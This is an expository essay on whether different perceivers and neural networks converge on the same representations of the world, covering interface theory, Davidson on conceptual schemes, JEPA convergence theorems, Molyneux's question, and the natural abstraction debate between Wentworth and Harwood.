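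Suppose an animal has to choose between two territories, each equally likely to contain any of five amounts of water. Too little causes thirst and too much causes floods, so the payoff peaks in the middle. Two perceivers can each see only two colours. One uses them to track the amount of water, while the other uses them to track the payoff.

| Amount of water | Payoff | Colour for the amount tracker | Colour for the payoff tracker |
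|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Red | Red |
| A little | 4 | Red | Green |
| A moderate amount | 10 | Green | Green |
| A lot | 4 | Green | Green |
| Too much | 0 | Green | Red |

Both perceivers choose a green territory when they can, and each has a 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 chance of being offered at least one green territory out of two. The payoff tracker's green territories are worth 6 on average and its red ones nothing, so it gains an average of 0.84 × 6 = 5.04. The amount tracker's green territories are worth 4.67 on average and its red ones 2, so it gains an average of 0.84 × 4.67 + 0.16 × 2 = 4.24. The payoff tracker does better even though drought and flood look the same to it. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark describe evolutionary games in which perceivers tuned to payoffs can drive accurate ones to extinction.

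*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* proves a more general theorem about choices based on uncertain evidence. A perceiver using the "truth" strategy identifies the most probable state of the world for each option and chooses the option whose most probable state has the highest payoff. A perceiver using the "fitness" strategy averages each option's payoff over all possible states, weighted by probability, and chooses the option with the highest average.

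Suppose the evidence gives one territory a 40 per cent chance of a moderate amount of water, a 30 per cent chance of none and a 30 per cent chance of too much. The other territory has a 60 per cent chance of a little water and a 40 per cent chance of a moderate amount. The truth strategy values the first territory at 10 and the second at 4, so it selects the first. But the average payoffs are 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the first and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 for the second. According to the theorem, the fitness strategy does consistently better, and its advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions.

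The theorem is weaker evidence against accurate perception than its name suggests. The truth strategy loses because it doesn't account for uncertainty. A perceiver that tracked all the probabilities and then weighed the payoffs would make the same choices as the fitness strategy, and would also know more about the water.

In a further argument for interface theory, *Interfacing consciousness* argues that payoffs generally don't preserve the structure of the world, and that the probability that an apple exists independently of our seeing it is almost certainly zero. For example, five different payoffs can be matched to five amounts of water in 120 ways, but the payoff steadily rises or falls with the amount in only two of them. With ten amounts, it does so in only two of 3,628,800 ways. If selection tunes perception to payoffs, the perceived order should therefore rarely match the real one.

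But this count treats every assignment of payoffs as equally likely. In nature, slightly more water usually has almost the same effect as slightly less, so payoffs preserve at least some facts about which amounts are close together. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* anticipates this kind of reply and argues that any restriction on payoffs must not assume what it is supposed to prove. A critic who appeals to the way water affects bodies relies partly on perception, but so does anyone who appeals to evolution, which biologists discovered by looking at animals and fossils. Interface theorists can avoid this problem by treating the theorem as the conditional claim that if perception estimates the true state of the world, selection will not favour it, but that claim alone does not tell us what the world is like.

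### When goals change

*Objects of consciousness* records a blunter objection, that perceiving the truth improves fitness when a tiger is charging at you. Two later replies make this objection more precise. Manolo Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argued that Hoffman's argument works only for simple agents that respond directly to a cue. Many animals have to combine several pieces of information to find out what is useful. The best amount of water, for example, may depend on how thirsty the animal is. An animal that perceives only "good" or "bad" can't adjust for changes in its thirst, whereas one that perceives the amount can work out the payoff each time. In such cases, Martínez argued, an agent that maximises usefulness must first represent the objective facts.

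Berke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that an animal's goals can change from one minute to the next, but its perceptual system changes far more slowly, so the same perceptions have to serve many goals. When they included several goals in evolutionary simulations, selection favoured accurate perception.

The two water perceivers show why. Suppose that half the time the animal has a second goal for which more water is always better, with payoffs of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. For this goal, the payoff tracker's green territories are worth (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4 on average, and its red ones are worth (0 + 8)/2 = 4. Its colours therefore don't help it choose, and it gains 4 on average. The amount tracker gains 0.84 × 6 + 0.16 × 1 = 5.2.

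| | First goal | Second goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount tracker | 4.24 | 5.20 | 4.72 |
| Payoff tracker | 5.04 | 4.00 | 4.52 |

The amount tracker does worse on the first goal but better overall. With more goals, the advantage of tracking something that matters to all of them should increase. But a perceiver benefits from accuracy only about differences that affect its goals. Human colour vision serves many purposes, yet we can't distinguish some physically different light spectra, called metamers, presumably because the difference rarely mattered to our ancestors.

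Interface theory is a version of imposition, since it assumes an objective world that causes our perceptions without resembling them. The theorem and the games show only that perceivers with limited senses may group things by what those things are worth to them. But whether a territory has enough water for an animal and not so much that it floods is also a fact about the world. To conclude that the world contains no lions or apples, interface theorists also need their claim that payoffs have almost nothing to do with the world's structure.

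### Could a way of dividing up the world be beyond translation?

Imposition and dependence often come with a picture in which a conceptual scheme organises something separate from it that is not yet organised. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that this picture makes no sense. He associated schemes with languages, so that two groups have different schemes only if they can't translate each other's languages. He then asked why we should call something a language if we couldn't translate any of it.

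An alien language might count as a language because it organises the world, but we can organise only things that have parts. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but being told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone would be baffling. If the alien language groups objects or experiences that we can also pick out, it must be much like ours.

An alien scheme might instead count as a language because it fits experience. Davidson argued that fitting all possible evidence just means being true, so such a scheme would be largely true but impossible to translate. He doubted that we understand this description. According to the logician Alfred Tarski, a theory of truth for German has to imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The last three words translate the German sentence, so we can't separate our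 idea of truth in a language from our ability to translate it.

We can make sense of smaller differences, but only against a background of agreement. Many languages have one word for both green and blue, and English speakers can explain it because both groups use their words for the same leaves and the same sky. Davidson imagined a friend who sees a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, which is a similar boat. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently from us and has made no mistake about the boat. To interpret people at all, we have to assume that they are right about most things, so we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours. Davidson did not conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because that claim also relies on the idea of a scheme.

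He thought that giving up this idea puts us back in direct touch with familiar objects, which make our sentences true or false. According to *Is internal realism a philosophy of scheme and content*, Richard Rorty concluded instead that we can move beyond the dispute between realists and their opponents once we stop thinking in terms of representation. The paper criticises Putnam's later position, internal realism, for its commitment to the idea of a scheme.

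Nagel's discussion of bats suggests an answer to Davidson. If intelligent bats could form no idea of human experience, they would be wrong to conclude that it had no definite character. He adds that there would have been transfinite numbers even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel replied to Davidson directly by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They couldn't understand or translate much of what we know, but it would still be true. We might be in the same position relative to some other beings.

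This is a good reply to the claim that we can't separate truth from translation into our own language. It is a weaker defense of the idea that a scheme could share nothing with ours, because the nine-year-olds could still talk to us about the sun, trees and dogs. It also doesn't support dependence, since it assumes that facts exist before anyone has the concepts to describe them.

Dependence therefore has the weakest case. Goodman's best example doesn't require it, and Davidson's argument undermines the idea of a structureless world that we organise. Imposition is harder to dismiss, because Kant may be right that we bring spatial representation to experience, and people's practices may help to make green a better category than grue. Neither point shows that the world itself lacks spatial relations or natural properties. The evidence from ticks, bats and cones and the replies to interface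 theory support selection, though on this view the perceiver still determines a good deal. For example, human cones determine that a mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light, but they don't determine the spectrum of either light.

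## What happens when systems receive very different inputs?

Artificial systems, like animals, can receive very different information about the same thing. A camera registers a lemon's colour and shape, a robot's fingers register its shape and texture, and a written description may mention all three or none. Whether two such systems can represent the lemon alike depends on how their inputs differ. A system that has only touch can't distinguish a yellow lemon from one dyed blue unless it gets the colour from another source, such as a description. Both touch and vision can provide the lemon's shape, but one does so through a series of pressures and the other through a pattern of light, so two systems may have the same information and organise it differently.

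### A theorem about encoders with different inputs

Huh and colleagues proved that vision and language networks would converge in an ideal world where every observation determines the event that produced it. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) extended this kind of argument to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA trains an encoder to give similar vectors to related inputs, such as two captions of one photograph. An encoder could do this trivially by giving every input the same vector, so training also has to keep the vectors spread out. In the version that Balestriero and LeCun analyse most fully, each of the k coordinates must have mean 0 and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the others.

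Suppose that one JEPA learns from photographs and another from text. The theorem states that a single rotation or reflection converts one encoder's vectors into the other's if both are optimal and three conditions hold:

- Injective observation: every photograph and every text determines the state of the world completely.
- Shared pairs: the training pairs join the same states, equally often, in both modalities.
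- Uniqueness: all the optimal encoders are rotations or reflections of one another.

As in Huh and colleagues' ideal world, photographs and texts are two sets of labels for the same states. Two encoders given the same pairs therefore solve the same optimisation problem, and by uniqueness their solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

Whether the learned features are unique depends on which states the training pairs join. Suppose a world has four equally common states, fox, wolf, hen and duck, and the encoder has one coordinate. The training pairs join each animal with itself 60 per cent of the time, its closest relative 30 per cent, and each of the other two 5 per cent. If the coordinate is 1 for two of the animals and −1 for the other two, the squared difference is 4 for a pair that crosses the division and 0 for any other pair. The training loss is the average squared difference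 over the pairs.

| The coordinate separates | Loss with these pairs | Loss if each animal is paired only with itself |
|---|---|---|
| fox and wolf from hen and duck | 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 | 0 |
| fox and hen from wolf and duck | 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 | 0 |
| fox and duck from wolf and hen | 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 | 0 |

Separating mammals from birds gives the lowest loss, and this optimum is unique except for its sign. An encoder with two coordinates would have no unique optimum, because the remaining distinctions all tie at 1.4. In general, the optimum is unique only if the last distinction that fits into the representation is strictly better than the next one, a condition known as a spectral gap.

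### When pairs never join different states

A month later, Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, argued that the theorem doesn't apply to the experiments that Balestriero and LeCun used to support it. Those experiments rely on captions, which break the injectivity condition. "A dog runs on the beach" fits photographs of many different dogs, beaches and skies. A text encoder must give that caption the same vector whichever photograph it describes, so it can't match an image encoder that tells the photographs apart. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real modalities lose information and that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

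Li's other objection applies even if observation is injective. Balestriero and LeCun informally describe a good training pair as two observations of one scene. If each observation determines the state, such pairs never join different states. The last column of the table shows the result. The image encoder could separate mammals from birds while the text encoder separates the fox and hen from the wolf and duck. Both have a loss of 0, but their outputs match for only two of the four animals, and reversing the sign of one coordinate changes which two. The average squared difference is 2 either way, the largest value possible after the best rotation or reflection.

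The problem gets worse in larger worlds. Li considers one with 60 states and an encoder with 8 coordinates. Each coordinate assigns a number to every state, and because these numbers must average 0, only 59 of them are free, for a total of 8 × 59 = 472. Fixing the 8 variances and 28 correlations removes 36 degrees of freedom, so the optimal encoders form a set with 436 dimensions. The rotations of any one encoder cover only 28 dimensions, so the optimal encoder is far from unique, even up to rotation. The theorem is valid, but its conditions can't all hold unless the encoder has 59 coordinates, enough to represent every distinction among the states.

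The formal version of the theorem also allows pairs that join different but related states, such as a fox and a wolf. Allowing these pairs keeps the theorem from being vacuous, though it still requires a spectral gap and injective observation. It also makes agreement between encoders less surprising. In the four-animal world, both encoders separate mammals from birds because the pairs rarely join a mammal with a bird. The theorem therefore shows that encoders with different inputs will agree if their training groups the same states together, but not that photographs and text would produce the same grouping on their own.

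### The least possible disagreement

Li's objection doesn't apply to another of Balestriero and LeCun's results, because that result doesn't require a unique optimum. It allows each state to have many observations that differ in ways the state doesn't determine. For example, two captions of one photograph may use different words, and two photographs of one scene may be taken from different viewpoints. This variation is called nuisance because an encoder in another modality has no access to it.

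Let ρ measure how much of an encoder's representation the scene explains. To calculate it, one isolates the part of the representation that depends on the scene, finds its standard deviation along each of its k main directions, and averages them. The result is 1 if the representation depends only on the scene and 0 if it depends only on nuisance. For two encoders of different modalities, the average squared distance between their vectors for the same scene, after the best rotation or reflection, is at least

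2k(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the lower of the two encoders' values. If k is 8 and ρ is 0.5, the bound is 2 × 8 × 0.5 = 8, half the maximum of 16. For example, suppose that four of a text encoder's coordinates depend only on the scene and the other four only on the wording. Nothing in an image encoder can predict the wording. Each of those four coordinates therefore contributes its own variance of 1 and the variance of its counterpart, also 1, for a total of 8. The error is exactly 8 if the other four coordinates match perfectly.

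The bound can prove that two encoders disagree but not that they agree. In the four-animal world, both encoders depend only on the animal, so ρ is 1 and the bound is 0. Yet if each animal is paired only with itself, the encoders can still disagree as much as possible.

Balestriero and LeCun measured ρ for three text encoders with almost the same architecture, trained on captions of the same 29,000 photographs. They compared the encoders' vectors with those of DINOv2, a separately trained image network. With k = 32, the maximum error is 64.

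| The text encoder learned from | ρ | Lower bound | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| different captions of one photograph | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| fragments of one caption | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| predicting the next token | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

The encoder that depended least on wording came closest to the image network, as the theory predicts. But the lower bound on the error due to wording is only a little more than a third of that encoder's total error. The rest could come from details of the photographs that captions leave out, or from the two networks organising the same information differently. The bound doesn't separate these possibilities.

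Balestriero and LeCun applied the same approach on a larger scale, training a text encoder with 109 million parameters on texts that accompany 940 million web images. On the captioned Wikipedia pictures that Huh and colleagues used, the encoder shared 18.4 per cent of its nearest neighbours with DINOv2, compared with 15.4 per cent for the best language model tested, which has 72 billion parameters. The encoder received only text, but a program that processes images had written two of the three texts for each image. In a smaller test, Balestriero and LeCun replaced these texts with paraphrases written without access to the images, and the overlap fell from 10.7 to 6.0 per cent. Much of the encoder's agreement with vision therefore depended on visual information from another system's descriptions.

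### Recognising a felt shape by sight

If two encoders with k coordinates each agree up to a rotation, then in the ideal case k suitable pairs of observations are enough to find the rotation. Eight suitable captioned photographs would therefore link an image encoder and a text encoder with eight coordinates each. With only five, the rotation among the remaining three dimensions would stay unknown.

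People may face a similar problem when they gain a new sense. In 1688, William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight on first seeing them. According to *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, this is usually read as a question about whether vision and touch share a spatial structure. The person has had no chance to learn how felt shapes look, so they could tell which shape is which only if the two kinds of experience resembled each other.

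Richard Held and colleagues tested this in 2011 with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth and could previously tell only light from dark. Within two days of surgery, each patient felt or saw a toy block and then had to choose the same block from two. They were right 98 per cent of the time when they felt both the sample and the choices, and 92 per cent when they saw both. When they felt the sample and saw the choices, they scored only 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Three of them later repeated the test with new blocks and did substantially better, one after only five days of ordinary visual experience.

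The patients could tell the shapes apart by sight or by touch but seemed to lack a way to convert between the two, which suggests that the two senses organise the same information differently. However, *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* reports the philosopher John Schwenkler's objection that the patients could have matched one seen block to another by simple features, such as the number of lines, without seeing either as a three-dimensional shape. If so, they failed to match shapes across the senses because they didn't yet have the visual information, and the experiment doesn't show whether vision and touch share a structure.

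One way to reduce this problem is to use flat shapes, which need less visual skill. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested three boys in Ethiopia with wooden blocks and flat pictures of them. Two had been born with cataracts in both eyes, and four or five days after surgery each chose correctly in 9 out of 10 trials, which someone guessing would do only about 1 per cent of the time. The third boy, who had been born with a cataract in one eye, was right in 6 out of 10, and a guesser would do at least that well 38 per cent of the time. His result is odd, since he had always been able to see with the other eye, and it shows how little ten trials can establish. The delay before testing also leaves Molyneux's question open, because a few days of sight may be enough to learn the connection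 between sight and touch.

Researchers can control an animal's experience more strictly. Elisabetta Versace and colleagues kept newly hatched chicks in darkness for 24 hours with either smooth or bumpy objects, then put them in the light with a smooth cube and a bumpy one, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Chicks prove vision and touch linked at birth*. The Conversation's *How newborn chicks are helping to settle a centuries old debate*, written by the study's lead researcher, reports that chicks that had touched smooth objects approached the smooth cube much more than the other chicks did. Chicks therefore have some link between touch and sight before they have used the two together. But the link concerns texture, while Molyneux asked about shape, and chicks hatch with more developed senses than human babies have.

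Balestriero and LeCun's encoders provide an artificial version of Molyneux's question. The researchers took vectors for 15,007 photographs and for the captions of 15,007 others, and searched for a rotation that would align the overall arrangement of the two sets, without using any information about which caption belongs to which photograph. With the text encoder trained on text from 940 million images, the rotation matched an average of 16 per cent of new photographs to the right caption out of 1,000, although results varied widely between runs. Guessing would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, and no text encoder trained in another way exceeded 0.3 per cent. Two modalities can therefore share enough structure to be matched without pairs, at least roughly. But the method needed thousands of examples from each modality, and a child two days after surgery has had very little visual experience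 to compare with touch.

### Colour without sight

People born blind can learn shapes by touch, but they have to learn about colour some other way. John Locke thought they could memorise facts such as "marigolds are yellow" but would not understand colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind people often don't know such facts but do understand much about colour.

Researchers in a 2019 study asked 20 people who had been blind from birth, and a sighted group, to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially about everything except colour. If the blind participants had simply remembered what others told them, colour should have been the easiest property for them, because sighted people found it the easiest to put into words. Their mistakes suggested that they instead inferred an animal's appearance from its kind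 and habitat. This works well for texture, since most mammals have fur, but badly for colour, since related animals can be white, brown or black.

A second study, in 2021, asked about objects more generally. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations, saying that a banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, a stop sign's colour has a purpose, and a car's colour is mostly a matter of taste.

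The blind participants had therefore learned much of the structure of colour from language and inference, but not all the individual facts. This differs from an encoder's failure to distinguish two inputs. Anyone can tell them in one sentence what colour bananas are. None of these tests addresses whether a sentence could also convey what yellow looks like, which is the question Nagel raised about bats.

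### Words about smelling and kicking

A language model trained only on text depends on this indirect route for everything. Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models rate about 4,400 words and compared the results with existing ratings from people. People had judged, for example, how pleasant each word's meaning was, how strongly they experienced it through sight or smell, and how much it involved moving the hands or feet.

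The models resembled people most on properties that have little to do with the senses or movement, such as pleasantness. They resembled people less on sensory properties and least on those that involve movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual properties, which suggests that missing input was at least part of the reason for the differences.

Text may still contain some of this information, since Huh and colleagues recovered a rough layout of colours from text-only models. People may write more about how colours compare than about which muscles they use to climb stairs. A model could also have the relevant information but use it differently from people when it rates words. The models in the study are several generations old, and most leading models now learn from images as well as text, so the exact gaps may have changed.

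The comparison with blindness is also imperfect, because a text-only model has no direct experience of anything. A blind person has felt fur, climbed stairs and been warmed by the sun, and can connect descriptions of other things to those experiences.

### Molecules as strings and as coordinates

Networks trained on photographs and captions may agree only because both kinds of data reflect human interests, so scientific data offer a stricter test. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of text that lists its atoms and bonds, while others receive the position of every atom.

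Models given molecules as strings and models given atomic positions arranged small molecules in noticeably similar ways. They aligned less closely than models with the same kind of input, but more closely than the best alignment Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. General language models given the strings aligned with the atomic-position models about as well as specialised string models did.

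Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this to the choice of molecules. The string for butane, CCCC, gives its chain of four carbon atoms but not how the chain is bent. In principle, many arrangements of atoms share that string, so it isn't an injective observation of the molecule's shape. But the collection contained molecules close to their most stable shapes, which the bonds largely determine, so the strings left out little that the coordinates included. If the collection had contained butane bent in several ways, a string model would have had to give them all the same vector. The explanation also fits proteins, whose sequences strongly constrain how they fold. Models of protein sequences aligned with models of protein structures almost twice as strongly as in the best cases for small molecules.

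Models that were better at predicting the energy of materials also had representations more like those of the best model. This is weaker evidence of a universal representation of matter, because these models all learned to predict much the same quantities, often from overlapping data. One exception, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and another model did outperform it on a broader test. Still, two different representations gave good predictions for the small molecules.

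Edamadaka and colleagues found that on materials like those in the training data, weak models' representations differed from one another, and models with the same training data tended to be most alike. They then gave models trained mainly on materials a set of large molecules very unlike that data. Nearly all the models predicted energies badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information because they left out the same things. Models with the same architecture were now most alike.

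Two systems can agree more when both have lost the same information, whereas information missing from only one of them limits their agreement. For example, ethanol and dimethyl ether both contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. Two models that registered only the number of atoms of each element would agree perfectly about every molecule, but neither could tell these two apart.

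### Galaxies as pictures and as spectra

Astronomers observe the same galaxies with instruments that record very different things. An ordinary telescope image shows a galaxy's shape but reduces the spectrum at each point to a few numbers. A spectrograph measures light at thousands of wavelengths but may record nothing about the galaxy's shape. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) used such observations to test eleven families of models, most of them trained on everyday images or text.

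They first measured how much physical information the models' representations contained. For 45,000 galaxies, they tried to predict three properties from a weighted sum of a model's activations: total stellar mass, the rate of star formation relative to that mass, and redshift, which indicates distance. Larger models generally did better, and those that did well with optical images also did well with infrared ones. This last result could occur even if the models described each galaxy differently, because a better image network might extract more information from any picture.

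Even a better network can't recover information that its instrument didn't record, and the instruments record different information about a galaxy. Infrared light comes mostly from small, long-lived stars and passes through dust more easily, so it is a good guide to a galaxy's mass but reveals little about new stars. Optical and ultraviolet light is a better guide to recent star formation. As expected, the models tended to predict mass and redshift better from the infrared images and star formation better from the optical ones.

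Borrell and colleagues then compared representations of 18,600 galaxies for which they had both optical images and spectra. One network was trained only on spectra, while the others took images. The more physics an image network's representation contained, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the spectrum network. For overall geometry, the trend was at most borderline. This pattern fits the hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. In an earlier version of *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues had presented similar results as support for convergence towards a shared representation in general.

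The trend was about four times as steep when Borrell and colleagues compared two sets of optical images as when they compared images with spectra, even though the optical comparison used 102,000 galaxies, which makes agreement on the ten nearest neighbours harder to reach. Images and spectra share some information, but probably less than two sets of images do. In 21 comparisons between image networks, removing the directions that predicted mass, star formation and redshift reduced agreement every time, while removing random directions did not. So at least part of what the networks had in common was information about the galaxies.

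The DINOv3 family of image networks was an exception. Its smaller members had been trained to imitate a much larger one. Among these, the larger networks were more like this teacher and less like networks from other families, although they contained at least as much physical information. Evidently, a network can have the information about a galaxy without arranging galaxies as other networks do.

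Different instruments can also miss the same things. In every model, the direction that predicted a galaxy's mass pointed partly the same way as the direction that predicted its redshift. Borrell and colleagues say this is mainly because telescopes detect distant galaxies only if they are bright, and bright galaxies tend to be massive. Distant, low-mass galaxies are therefore mostly missing from the data. The directions come from a catalogue with this bias, so they may reflect the catalogue more than how the networks organise galaxies. But a network that learned from such observations would have the same bias, whether it received images or spectra.

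## Can a capable system get past the limits of its inputs?

A network trained on a catalogue of galaxies can learn only from what the telescopes recorded, but astronomers who suspect that faint galaxies are missing can build a more sensitive telescope. If every capable system can extend its inputs like this, differences between sensors may matter only while systems are weak. Alignment researchers disagree about this, and about what else two systems need in common to share concepts.

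### Two cameras and a board of 36 squares

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same concepts. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when systems do converge, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. If two systems have the same goals and explore the same world, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first develops a concept of blue. Harwood expects defenders of the hypothesis to attribute this difference to the camera, but that would limit the hypothesis to systems with similar sensors. It must also require similar environments, since nobody expects a person who has never come across a laptop to have a concept of one.

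Harwood uses a simple game to argue for two more requirements. The board has six rows of six squares, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. The final score is the number of black squares in the top half plus the number of white squares in the bottom half. A program could have a separate rule for each square and colour, which makes 36 × 2 = 72 rules. It could also sort the squares into a top half and a bottom half and use only four rules, such as "if the square is in the top half and white, flip it". Both programs play perfectly, but only the short one uses the concept of a half. Two systems may therefore need similar limits on memory to arrive at the same concepts.

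They may also need similar goals. Suppose another player has the same board and the same limit on program length, but scores points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the four-by-four block in the middle. Each half of the board contains 8 of the 16 middle squares, so knowing which half a square is in reveals nothing about which colour scores points there. Harwood expects this player to form concepts of the middle and the edge, and to have no use for halves. With all four requirements added, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

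One commenter on the post pointed out that if both players shared a board, each would have to predict the other's moves and so would have reason to learn the other's concepts. Systems with different goals can therefore share concepts, at least when each is part of the other's environment.

### Extending the senses

In his reply to Harwood's post, Wentworth accepted only the requirement of a shared environment. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. In his view, different sensors only raise the level of capability two systems need to converge. He added that the hypothesis would be false if systems with different goals and constraints didn't converge even when those goals and constraints rewarded general-purpose abilities and the systems acquired them. The pixel game doesn't reward such abilities, since four rules are enough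 to win it.

Wentworth thinks a system could model the world without natural abstractions, for example by simulating every particle, but this might take exponentially more computation. He expects reasoning that is correct and takes little computation to rely on natural abstractions, which he believes form a discrete set. A weaker or more specialised system may use only some of them.

In an earlier conversation with Wentworth, Soto worked out how instruments could make an observer's original sensors matter less. At first, an observer can distinguish only those states of the world that affect its receptors differently. It can ignore some of these distinctions, and although it can't add to them just by thinking, it can use them to build instruments that reveal others, such as thermal cameras, which turn infrared light into visible colours. This works because the laws of physics connect what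 people can sense to what they can't. Two observers who keep building instruments should therefore end up able to track much the same things, even if their original sensors differed. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments that the starting point would have little lasting influence.

The system with the black-and-white camera could recover colour by using a filter. If a yellow ball and a blue ball look the same shade of grey to it, putting a blue filter in front of the lens makes the yellow ball dark and leaves the blue one light. A network trained on a fixed collection of black-and-white photographs can't add a filter, however capable it is, so it can learn the balls' colours only if something else in its data indicates them. Getting past the limits of a system's inputs therefore takes intelligence plus either a way of acting on the world or help from someone who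 has one.

On Harwood's view, changing a system's goals or constraints will change its concepts, even if its inputs stay the same. On Wentworth's view, such differences will shrink as systems become more general and capable. The two views largely agree about narrow systems, which researchers have studied most closely.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Some quantities are missing from a system's inputs but can be calculated from them. For example, a list of a planet's positions doesn't include the force of gravity on it, but that force determines how the planet's path bends. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would learn about this force. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next positions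 accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of their variation.

The simulated orbits can be predicted accurately without Newton's law of gravity. The planets didn't pull on one another, so each followed an ellipse around its sun, and Johannes Kepler could predict such orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained them. To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small number of examples to predict forces. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would need few examples to predict the other forces correctly.

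The transformer's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a simple formula that matched them. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave another model the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the same method recovered Newton's law. They concluded that the transformer behaved as if it had a patchwork of rules instead of a single law.

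Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning destroyed the information it was supposed to detect. They repeated the experiment without changing the trained network, and looked for a weighted sum of its activations that predicted the force. On orbits unlike those in training, this sum correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw inputs. After fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated at only 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained suns of only one mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance as it adapted to them.

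Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernovae, but none learned to predict them well. A weighted sum of the activations had a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the energy of the gas. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 because the network learned about energy during fine-tuning.

The correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that the orbit network contained information about force, but it doesn't show that the network used it to predict orbits. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) treats these as separate questions and proposes ways to test whether a network relies on a physical law under all the conditions where the law holds.

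Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the number of past positions a network can see affects which of the two descriptions it learns. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to them during training, which made the network better at recovering from its own errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see and measured how well weighted sums of its activations predicted the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit, with 1 as a perfect score.

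| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Without gravity, a planet would repeat its last step, so its next position would be its current position plus that step. A network given only two positions can calculate this, but it then needs the gravitational force to correct the result. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The network given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because noise in any single position has less effect on a curve fitted to a hundred.

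This is a version of Harwood's pixel game with a real network. The two networks learned different concepts because they had different memory limits, though the world and the training method were the same. They still had a lot in common, since each contained a fair approximation of the quantities the other mainly represented. All the suns had the same mass, so the force on a planet can be calculated from its ellipse and its position on that ellipse.

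Wentworth could reply that both networks were narrow. Ellipses are enough to describe the motion of a planet subject only to its sun's gravity, but not that of a spacecraft firing its engine, whereas forces work for both. A system that had to handle many kinds of motion would therefore benefit from learning about forces. Liu and colleagues speculate along similar lines. The reply is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a lack of generality could explain any failure to converge. Testing it would require a measure of generality that doesn't depend on which concepts a system uses.

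### What AlphaZero taught four chess champions

AlphaZero plays chess better than people do, and it learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, that its activations corresponded to many human chess concepts. This supports Wentworth's view, because AlphaZero's training and hardware have little in common with a human player's.

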